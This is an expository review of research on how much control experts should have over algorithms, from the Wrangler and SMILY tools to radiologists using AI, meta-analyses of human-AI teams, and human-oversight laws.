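Wrangler is a tool for cleaning up messy data. Suppose an analyst needs the postcodes from a column of addresses. The analyst highlights the postcode in one address instead of writing code. The software predicts several rules that could explain the choice, such as "take the last word", and previews what each would do to the whole column. The analyst picks a rule, changes it if necessary, and the software adds it to a script that will also run on new data. The script, written in a small language designed for this purpose, is the shared representation.

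In Wrangler, the analyst shows the software what to look for and then chooses among its proposals, whereas a person who adjusts a finished forecast can change only the output. Wrangler's suggestions were most useful for tasks people find hard, such as describing a text pattern exactly. People were better at tasks such as writing arbitrary formulas, where the software had little information to work from. Users liked suggestions that followed something they had done but often ignored unprompted ones. This is some evidence against Maes's hope for programs that take the initiative.

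Voyager recommends charts related to the one an analyst is looking at, to help keep analysts from fixing on one relationship and overlooking the rest of the data. Compared with existing tools, it led people to see over four times as many combinations of variables and to interact with more than twice as many. One user called the suggestions good but "spoiling", because "I start thinking less". Both figures measure how widely people explored, and wider exploration doesn't necessarily mean better understanding.

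The evidence from translation is better, because it includes the quality of the work. Heer and his colleagues tested professional Arabic, French and German translators on post-editing, the simplest kind of help, in which software translates the whole text and the translator corrects it. Post-editing saved time and improved quality compared with translating unaided. But users tend to find it tedious, as the dissertation behind this work, *Mixed-initiative natural language translation*, notes. The dissertation therefore introduced an interactive tool that suggests the next phrase as the translator types and revises its suggestions to fit the text so far.

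Interactive translation was slightly slower than post-editing but gave better translations. The translators entered over 99% of the characters by accepting suggestions or using the tool's other aids. By that measure the work was almost entirely automated, but they still shaped the text phrase by phrase. Their choices were also more useful for retraining the software than corrections from post-editing. This is probably the best support for Heer's argument, since greater involvement by the translators improved both the translations and the software.

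Some translators still felt they had lost something. One said the software was "putting words in [my] head" and distracted from the translator's own process. A person can choose every phrase but only from what the machine offers, and you can't see this from a count of accepted suggestions. The results are also dated, because machine translation has improved enormously since these experiments. Translators now have fewer errors to correct and less to gain by steering. The results Heer listed also don't include a score for the machine's translation by itself, which is needed to measure what the translator added.

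Heer's tools have another limitation that matters for medicine. People can read Wrangler's language because people wrote it, but a modern image-recognition system works with long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a doctor. Heer left open whether people could find useful features in such a system and help guide it.

### Steering an image search

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google team's attempt to give doctors that kind of guidance. The team built SMILY ("Similar Medical Images Like Yours") for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. A pathologist who is unsure about a prostate sample often looks for similar images in textbooks or online. SMILY finds similar images from past patients and shows them with their diagnoses, but it does not propose a diagnosis itself.

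It is hard to define what makes two images "similar". A pathologist grades prostate cancer partly by whether the glands, small rounded structures in the tissue, have fused together. A search algorithm may instead match the colour of the stain or a large patch of harmless tissue. The features that matter also change between cases and even within one case. One pathologist said that inflammation might be interesting at one moment and a distraction at the next.

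SMILY searches for images using a neural network, a program that has learned to recognise patterns from many examples. The network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, which works like a set of coordinates in a space with 128 dimensions. Images in which the network detects similar patterns lie close together. When a pathologist submits a new image, the software calculates its position and shows the nearest images in the database, about 15 to a page.

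Pathologists can steer the search in three ways, none of which changes the network:

- **Refine by region.** The pathologist draws a box around part of the image, such as a single gland, and the software searches again with only that part. If the box is too long and thin for the network, a red outline shows the area it will really use.
- **Refine by example.** The pathologist selects results that show the right feature. The software averages their embeddings and searches from the average, ignoring the original image.
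- **Refine by concept.** The pathologist moves a slider to ask for more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands.

The slider is the most original of the three. It depends on a discovery about embeddings, that a direction in the space can correspond to an idea people recognise even if nobody taught the network that idea. The team made a slider for fused glands as follows:

1. Two pathologists went through 100 images and marked which of them contained fused glands.
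2. The network gave the position of each image in the space.
3. A linear classifier, a simple program that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, learned to separate images with fused glands from images without them.
4. The direction at right angles to that boundary, towards the images with fused glands, became the concept's direction, *V*.
5. If a pathologist sets the slider to +0.5, the software moves the query from its original position *q* to *q* + 0.5*V*, and returns the images nearest to the new point.

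Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that the query is at (2, 1) and *V* is (0, 1). Image A is at (2.2, 0.9), a distance of 0.22 from the query, and image B is at (2.1, 1.7), a distance of 0.71, so the search ranks A first. Setting the slider to +0.5 moves the query to (2, 1.5) without moving either image or changing the network. Image A is now 0.63 away and B is 0.22 away, so the search ranks B first.

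Making a slider takes few labelled images. Directions learned from only 20 images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those learned from all the labels (1 means that two directions are identical). Sliders can also produce unexpected results. Pathologists who moved the slider away from fused glands expected separate glands, but sometimes got tissue with no glands at all, because the classifier had learned to distinguish fused glands from everything else. The team fixed this by training the classifier on the opposite concept instead.

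Cai and colleagues checked that the tools worked before testing whether they helped anyone. Pathologists rated from 1 to 7 how strongly a chosen feature appeared in the search results, without knowing which results came from a refined search.

| Tool | Rating without refinement | Rating with refinement | Cases with more of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Example | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
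| Concept | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

Choosing examples was the least reliable method, partly because an image that shows the right feature usually shows several others, and the average includes them all. The pathologists had real control over the search, unlike the volunteers who could move a forecast by two points.

### What the pathologists gained

Cai and colleagues then asked 12 pathologists, who averaged almost ten years' experience after training, to assess six prostate images each on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. Each participant used SMILY for three images and a conventional search tool for the other three. The conventional tool listed images in order of similarity and gave users no way to steer the search. All ratings were out of 7, and every difference in the table was statistically significant.

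| Rating | Plain list | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| The system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| The system's benevolence | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Willingness to keep using it in practice | 2.67 | 5.58 |

All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". They reported less work with it, even though it gave them more controls. With the plain list they paged through irrelevant pictures, moving on 2.6 pages on average, while with SMILY they mostly stayed on the first page and refined the search.

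Cai and colleagues measured two parts of trust, capability and benevolence. Both rose, but benevolence rose far more. They suggest that a system seems better intentioned when it adapts to what the user cares about. The higher capability rating may also be justified, since a search that people can redirect can find things that a fixed search can't.

They conclude that automation and agency can help each other. Some control lets experts get useful results from an imperfect algorithm that they might otherwise give up on after a few bad ones. The experts then see what it can do and trust it more. The adjustable-forecast experiments suggested a different explanation for why control works, since people accepted a model more readily even when they could hardly improve its answers.

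The study is weakest on accuracy. It found no significant difference between the two tools in diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) or in the pathologists' confidence (p = 0.7). This is poor evidence that the tools are equally accurate, because the 12 pathologists made only 72 diagnoses, 36 with each tool. If about half of such difficult diagnoses are right, a simple calculation suggests that the tools would have to differ by some 23 percentage points for the difference to be significant. SMILY could therefore have made diagnosis considerably better or worse without the study detecting it. Accuracy is also hard to score on images whose diagnosis experts dispute. Cai and colleagues say that only a full clinical trial could find subtle differences.

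So trust rose without any measured gain in accuracy, and the study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. It also didn't test pathologists working without a search tool or software making the diagnosis alone, so it leaves open whether image search helps pathologists at all and whether a pathologist with SMILY would beat a fully automated system. The usual ratios for appropriate reliance don't apply to SMILY because it gives no diagnosis that a doctor could wrongly accept or reject.

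Even the rise in trust may not come entirely from steering. Unlike the plain list, SMILY also let pathologists group results by diagnosis, see more variety within a diagnosis, and view a chart of how close each result was to the query. The sessions lasted a few hours, so they couldn't show whether pathologists would still like the tool after it had misled them on a real patient.

### Testing the algorithm

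The pathologists also used the controls to find out how the algorithm worked, although the designers had not built them for that. When a search returned strange images, they formed theories about what the software had matched, such as a few odd cell nuclei or a large harmless gland at the edge, and then tested them. One pathologist wanted to cut a second gland out of the image and search again to see whether the strange results would disappear.

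When a result is unexpected, the software may have matched something irrelevant, or it may have found something the doctor missed. One participant kept getting images of PIN, a condition in which the prostate has abnormal cells that are not yet cancer, and began to question their own reading. A plain list of results would leave the doctor to guess whether they or the software was wrong, but SMILY lets them crop out the part of the image that seems to be producing the PIN results. If those results disappear, that part was responsible, and the doctor can look at it again and decide whether it matters.

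Steering therefore lets an expert investigate a suspicious answer before deciding what to do about it. Software usually supplies the explanations of an algorithm, but here the doctors ran small experiments and drew their own conclusions. Some of those conclusions were probably mistaken (one participant suspected that the system was trying to imitate the human brain), and the study didn't check them against what the network does.

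The same tools can mislead a doctor who already favours a diagnosis. Suppose a pathologist suspects grade 4 cancer, in which fused glands are common, and a first search returns seven images of grade 4 and eight of grade 3. The pathologist moves the slider towards fused glands, and the next search returns twelve of grade 4 and three of grade 3. The results changed because the pathologist asked for images that tend to be grade 4. The evidence for grade 4 now looks stronger, although the patient's tissue is the same. Some participants said that seeing more and more similar images in the category they expected reassured them.

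One pathologist asked how much of the result was just "my subjective interpretation" coming back. Cai and colleagues also recognise this risk and call it confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. They found no sign that it had made decisions worse, but their study was so small that it could have detected only a large effect. They suggest that software could point out refinements the doctor hasn't tried, or growing evidence for a diagnosis the doctor isn't considering.

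Some pathologists found a better use for the sliders than confirming a suspicion. They moved the fused-glands slider through its whole range, looked at the diagnoses along the way, and judged where their own patient's tissue belonged. This use of the slider helps doctors compare the tissue with both grades, but they still have to look at the tissue themselves to make the comparison.

Cai and colleagues think expert control would still be needed with a better algorithm, because no algorithm can know from the image alone which feature a doctor is interested in at that moment. That is persuasive for a search tool, whose purpose is to answer the doctor's question, but less so for diagnostic software, because whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on what the doctor is interested in. If such software became accurate enough, the case for letting doctors steer it would rest on information only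 the doctor has and on the need for someone to be accountable for the result.

### Teaching the model during the work

*Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes Impetus, a tool for detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Unlike SMILY, which let doctors work around the faults of an unchanged algorithm, Impetus lets them correct the algorithm itself. Tissue varies so much between patients that a model trained on one group often does badly on another, so Impetus learns from the pathologist using it.

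The software first draws two boxes around areas that look unlike the rest of the slide and may contain a tumour. The pathologist labels each box as tumour or normal and can draw more. The boxes can be rough, because the software identifies which parts of a "tumour" box are likely to be cancerous. It then retrains on these labels and makes new predictions for the whole slide. Pathologists would be marking suspicious areas anyway, so Gu and colleagues hoped that collecting the training data would add little work.

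Impetus then does more on its own when its confidence is higher. At high confidence, it marks a slide as diagnosed, though the pathologist may reopen it. At medium confidence, it fills in a diagnosis for the pathologist to confirm or correct. At low confidence, it shows only the slide and leaves the diagnosis to the pathologist. Under the team's rules, a slide can reach high confidence only if the software labels more than 200 small patches of it as tumour. Impetus can therefore diagnose extensive cancer on its own, but it never declares a slide free of cancer without the pathologist.

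This example fits Shneiderman's two dimensions less neatly. Over a day's work, automation and control rise together, because each label the pathologist gives changes how the software reads later slides, which gives the pathologist more control than a fixed model would. On any one slide, though, the more Impetus does, the less the pathologist does, as on the old single scale. A patient whose slide the software diagnosed by itself would probably care more about the pathologist's control over that slide than over the whole day.

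Eight medical professionals from the pathology department at UCLA Health, with one to 43 years' experience, tried Impetus. Each diagnosed 12 slides with it and four with a basic image viewer, which gave them a point of comparison but was not a proper control. The researchers mainly wanted to learn how doctors would work with such a system, and the study was too small and uneven to test accuracy or speed.

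In almost every session the pathologists began with the recommended boxes. Several found them a helpful place to start, but others couldn't see why the software had chosen those areas. All of them had understood the general explanation that the boxes marked visual outliers, but it didn't help when a particular box looked random. Gu and colleagues recommend that such a system show the evidence for each suggestion. One pathologist found the work easier because they were looking only at the recommended areas "and not focusing on the other areas". This saves effort if the boxes contain all the cancer, but a doctor who works this way could easily miss a tumour outside them.

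Gu and colleagues concluded that doctors can label images as they work with acceptable extra effort, but that the software should show them how their labels have improved it. Doctors have a practical reason to want this feedback as well as a motivational one, because a model that learns from one doctor's labels can also learn that doctor's mistakes. If its output then matches the doctor's reading of the next slide, the match is weak evidence that either is right.

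## The case that expert discretion lowers accuracy

The spare-parts merchants' success is surprising because, in a much older body of research, formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. Since Meehl's 1954 book, psychologists have compared two ways of making a prediction from the same facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the facts over, sometimes with colleagues at a case conference. Statistical prediction uses a formula that combines the facts by a fixed rule.

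Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 comparisons of expert and formula predictions and found that the formula almost always did as well as the expert or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour, but substantially better in only 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

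The research suggests that experts are worse than a formula at combining what they and others have observed. It provides little evidence that they are poor observers, since the formula's inputs can themselves be human judgments, such as an interviewer's rating.

Critics of expert discretion argue that if a formula is more accurate than an expert, letting the expert change its answers will add error. That doesn't strictly follow, because even a weak forecaster can improve a strong one's accuracy by changing answers that are wrong. Meehl himself described a case in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, so the observer should ignore the formula. To find out whether people improve forecasts in practice, researchers have to let some of them change the formula's answers and prevent others from doing so.

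### People who know no more than the algorithm

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran a test of this kind with 292 people, more than half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich. The task, taken from Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, was to predict American students' maths percentiles from nine facts about each student. Participants chose between a statistical model's recommendations and another person's, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers matched the two sources so that their recommendations never differed by more than two percentiles. One group had to submit the recommendations unchanged, while the other could adjust them freely.

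Participants who could not change the model's predictions chose the model 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust the predictions raised this share by 7 percentage points, but it also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = 0.04). Those who could adjust were nevertheless more confident in their final predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

People also intervened less on the least accurate recommendations, which is a problem if human oversight is meant to catch the algorithm's worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others, and the changes they made were smaller (9.6 percentiles against 11.3).

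The participants may not have been able to do better, because they saw the same nine facts about each student as the model. Its worst errors concern students who do much better or worse than their profiles suggest, such as a student with an unpromising profile who is brilliant at maths. A teacher who knew the student might have caught the mistake, but nothing in the profile would reveal it. Sele and Chugunova accept that the result depends on what the overseer knows, but suspect that experts would have relied on the recommendations less than the participants did, and so might have done even worse.

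### Radiologists with and without AI

A better test would use experts who have private information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. Each read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and any laboratory results.

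The AI was CheXpert, an image-recognition model from 2019. It was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each of 14 conditions. It used only the image, so the clinical history was private information available only to radiologists. The main results concern two broad conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities in the heart or the centre of the chest.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored every answer against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with those specialists, who could all be wrong about the same patient. The specialists had also seen the clinical history, which the AI had not, so the comparison was somewhat harder for the AI. The findings held when the researchers defined the correct diagnosis in several other ways.

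The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions with a radiologist's unassisted answers would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists' answers did add useful information. Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while showing them the clinical history reduced their error by 4.0%.

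Simple algorithm aversion can't explain this. The radiologists did use the predictions, which moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Only 16% said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% said it was unlikely to help in practice.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI put the probability of a condition close to zero, but did harm when it gave an intermediate probability. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed those who had been confident, and usually right, that the patient did not have the condition. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. The losses are odd because extra information should never hurt people who know how to use it, since they could always ignore it.

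### Two errors in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a formula for how people revise their beliefs. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 50% is odds of 1 and 75% is odds of 3:

log(new odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how much more common the AI's score is among patients with the condition than among those without it. A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own (*d*). For the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect.

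The other error is in the likelihood ratio. The radiologist and the AI are looking at the same X-ray, so the AI's score partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen. To use the score correctly, the radiologist has to count only the information it adds. The formula fitted the data best on the assumption that radiologists skip this step and treat the score as independent evidence.

This can make them revise their opinion in the wrong direction. In an invented example, a radiologist sees a shadow on a lung and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The software then gives a middling score. Of all patients, 30% of those with the disease get a middling score but only 10% of healthy ones do, because most healthy lungs look clear and score low. The score therefore seems to be evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of 3.

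But this patient's lungs don't look clear. Among patients with a similar shadow, 60% of those who are healthy get a middling score, compared with 30% of those who have the disease. Most of the other patients with the disease score high. The correct likelihood ratio for this patient is therefore 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5, so the radiologist should become less worried.

| How the radiologist uses the score | New odds | New probability |
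|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.5 | 33% |
| With too little weight (*b* = 0.26) | 0.5^0.26 = 0.84 | 46% |
| As independent evidence | 3 | 75% |
| As independent evidence, with too little weight | 3^0.26 = 1.33 | 57% |

(The value of *d* makes no difference here, because the radiologist started at odds of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.)

A radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI's score too little weight still ends up closer to the truth than before. The harm comes from treating the score as independent evidence, and in this example underweighting the score limits that harm. A hospital that urged its radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them what the score adds, might therefore make their judgments less accurate.

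The researchers estimate that radiologists who treated the AI as independent would revise in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI's predictions increased their error by 0.042, compared with an average error of 0.22. In another 52.4%, they would revise in the right direction but risk going too far, and error rose by 0.032. In the remaining 25.1%, they would not go too far, and error fell by 0.095. Weighted by frequency, these changes nearly cancel out, which fits the lack of any average benefit.

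This explanation is less certain than the finding that the AI did not help on average, which comes directly from the experiment and would hold even if the formula were wrong. The researchers could not observe what a radiologist had noticed in an X-ray, so they had to infer it from the probabilities the radiologist reported. They also had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

### Dividing the cases

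If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's score with their own judgment, a hospital could leave each case to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the assisted radiologist at each level of the AI's score. When the score was close to zero, seeing it helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the score was in the middle of the range, radiologists did best without seeing it. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI. An assisted radiologist was therefore the best choice in few cases.

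The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how bad it is to miss a disease. The researchers priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and estimated, from the radiologists' own recommendations, that a false alarm is about half as bad as a miss. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. This division would be more accurate than having radiologists read every case and would save about $4.90 of their time per patient.

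The recommendation depends on the assumption that radiologists will go on making the same mistakes. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would do best with the AI's help in many more cases, and the researchers suggest that training or experience might make this possible. They calculated their policy from the experiment's data and did not test it in practice. Radiologists who knew that the software had already handled the easy cases might read the remaining X-rays differently. Some screening programmes now hand over whole cases to AI, which provides a more direct test.

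### How the systems have changed

CheXpert is old by the standards of medical AI. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* describes newer systems that draft the whole X-ray report for a radiologist to edit. In one of the studies it lists, the drafts made reporting faster and helped radiologists find more disease without lowering report quality. Language models can also read a patient's notes and laboratory results, which CheXpert lacked. Privacy rules and the work of preparing records made this information hard to collect for training, but these practical obstacles don't give doctors a permanent advantage.

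Early trials of language models produced a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% among physicians with a language model and 74% among those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unassisted physicians.

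Structuring how clinicians and AI work together seems to help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's score.

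Doctors may also use a system differently once they know it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced approved software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. The death rate among patients did not change, but it is too crude a measure to show which explanation is right. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

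### The average over many experiments

Radiology might be unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had all tested the human, the AI and the two together. The pairs did much better than humans alone (g = 0.64, where g, like d, is a difference in standard deviations). Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse:

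| Kind of task | Pair compared with the better of human or AI (g) |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 |
| Deciding between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| Tasks where the AI alone beat the human alone | −0.54 |
| Tasks where the human alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide between a person and an AI. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the software. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

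The last two rows matter more for the argument about discretion. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with experiments in which people did two tasks with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed separately. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is wrong. If so, discretion is most valuable when experts are still better than the machine, and fewer experts will be as the machine improves.

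To act on these results, an employer has to know in advance whether the expert or the AI performs better. The figures also average over very different experiments, and almost all of the variation in their results reflects real differences rather than chance. Particular workplaces could therefore see large gains even though the average is a loss.

*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 review of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, found much the same in an almost entirely different set of studies. Human-AI pairs beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The margins of error are too wide to show that the shortfall has grown since the earlier review. Results were better when the human and the AI took different parts of a task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways. AI agents carried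 out the review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which would catch frequent errors but not rare ones.

Reviews that compare assisted experts only with unassisted ones look far more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 survey of this kind, covers 140 reports, of which 121 described positive results. But many of those results concerned speed or user acceptance.

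### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice, and participants never found out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any condition with such feedback.

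Human-AI pairs that received feedback did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (g = 0.12), and pairs without it did slightly worse (g = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 for pairs that received feedback and a loss of 0.31 for those that didn't. This makes sense if explanations only help people who can check whether they led to the right answer, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could otherwise do harm.

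None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. The gain with explanations comes from only 24 results. Learning may well reduce the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found, but feedback is easier to provide in a laboratory than in a hospital, and the professions that most need to learn from it often get the least. A radiologist, for example, may hear what became of a patient months later, or never.

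A reanalysis of the radiologists' data suggests that self-knowledge matters too. Agarwal and colleagues report that Martin, in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI. Experience and unassisted skill did not reliably predict who would gain. On this evidence, a hospital could not solve the problem by letting only its senior doctors override the AI.

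### Using human judgment without a veto

The strongest evidence that experts can still contribute comes from research that takes the final decision away from them. Volunteers in laboratory tasks rarely have private information, but the radiologists knew something that the AI's predictions left out. Among patients with similar AI scores, the radiologists' unassisted estimates were higher for those who had the condition. The radiologists had difficulty combining their own information with the AI's predictions, but a formula can do that.

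Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tried this with 2,133 vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients' symptoms and test results. Physicians had entered 40,762 answers on an online platform, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for a ranked list of five diagnoses per vignette. All five models are now well behind the best.

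Software first translated the lists into standard medical terms, so that different names for a disease counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis then scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight that reflected how accurate its source had been on other cases. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model lists the blood clot and then heart failure. If the two have equal weight, the blood clot scores 1.5 in total, pneumonia 1 and heart failure 0.5, so the combined diagnosis is the blood clot, which the physician had ranked second.

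One physician combined with one model did better than either alone. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding a single physician's list still improved their combined answer, because physicians and models tend to make different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30–38% of the time. The models were more likely to share each other's errors, so another model was less useful as a check than a physician.

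The benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic. The platform's editors had chosen the vignettes partly for their educational value and may have left out the most routine and the rarest patients. Adding a physician also helped the best model least, and models have improved a lot since then. The experiment shows that a weaker human's opinion can still improve a good model's accuracy, but it can't show how long this will remain true.

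No physician in this arrangement could insist on a diagnosis. Each had a weighted vote, and the diagnosis was calculated from the votes. That may be hard to accept in medicine, where somebody has to answer for the result. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that leaves the final decision with a person. A human and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

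The researchers simulated this method using more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. However, it required a second person's time in 22–49% of cases.

The method works because people rarely change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, and the second person backed them only 47% of the time. But the AI was right in about 21 of every 100 cases by disagreeing with the first person, and wrong in about 13. A rough calculation from these averages gives the number of disagreements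 that end in the right answer:

| Who settles the disagreement | When the AI is right (21) | When the AI is wrong (13) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, judging independently | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

The second person settles more disagreements correctly than the first, but on average no more than always accepting the AI's answer would. The method did better than the AI alone in some of the ten tasks and worse in others. Its main advantage over following the AI is therefore that a person has endorsed every answer.

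The method also makes poor use of private information unless the first person can pass it on. A doctor who knows about a patient's old lung injury may rightly read a shadow as a scar. If the second doctor sees only the scan and agrees with the software that the shadow is cancer, the first doctor is outvoted despite being the only one who knew about the injury.

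## The case that a right to override is not enough to give experts control

The arguments about accuracy assume that experts who are allowed to override an algorithm are free to do so. In experiments they usually are, because a volunteer who changes a forecast has time to think and won't have to defend the change. A doctor may have only three minutes to read a scan and a manager who counts how often the doctor overrides the software, and may later have to explain to a lawyer why they ignored a warning. Some researchers therefore distinguish formal control, the right to change an algorithm's answer, from effective control, which also requires the time, information and security to use that right. They argue that many experts have formal control but little effective control.

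### Laws that put a person in charge

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to check the output. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some forbid agencies to leave a decision "solely" to a machine, some require that officials be allowed to depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement, which may include training or an explanation of the output.

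Green finds two flaws in these policies. People are generally bad at the job the policies give them, since they often follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. The policies also make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can point to the official who checks its software instead of having to show that the software is safe. If the software harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

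A ban on solely automated decisions is especially easy to satisfy on paper, because an agency only has to have a clerk click "approve" on each case. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains such a ban, with exceptions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the ban harder to evade by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Under that ruling, whether the ban applies depends on how much the person at the end of the process really decides.

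Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval. This standard would be hard to meet, because few studies test the human alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. It could also keep out useful algorithms, while the officials they would assist do not have to prove their own accuracy.

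Lawmakers have mostly kept to the older approach. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is "quickly becoming the default answer" in US public-sector AI policy. One practical reason to doubt this approach is that overseers have many cases to get through and "are on a tight schedule", as Green told the Financial Times (quoted in the Ford School's *In the Media*, 2025).

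### Radiologists and tools that give no reasons

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied what experts do under such conditions. Over ten months in a large American teaching hospital, they watched 40 radiologists form more than 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The three departments that used AI tools all worked under time pressure. In each, the radiologist reached a diagnosis first, then looked at the AI's answer and was free to accept or ignore it. According to published research, the tools performed about as well as radiologists, but their answers came without explanations.

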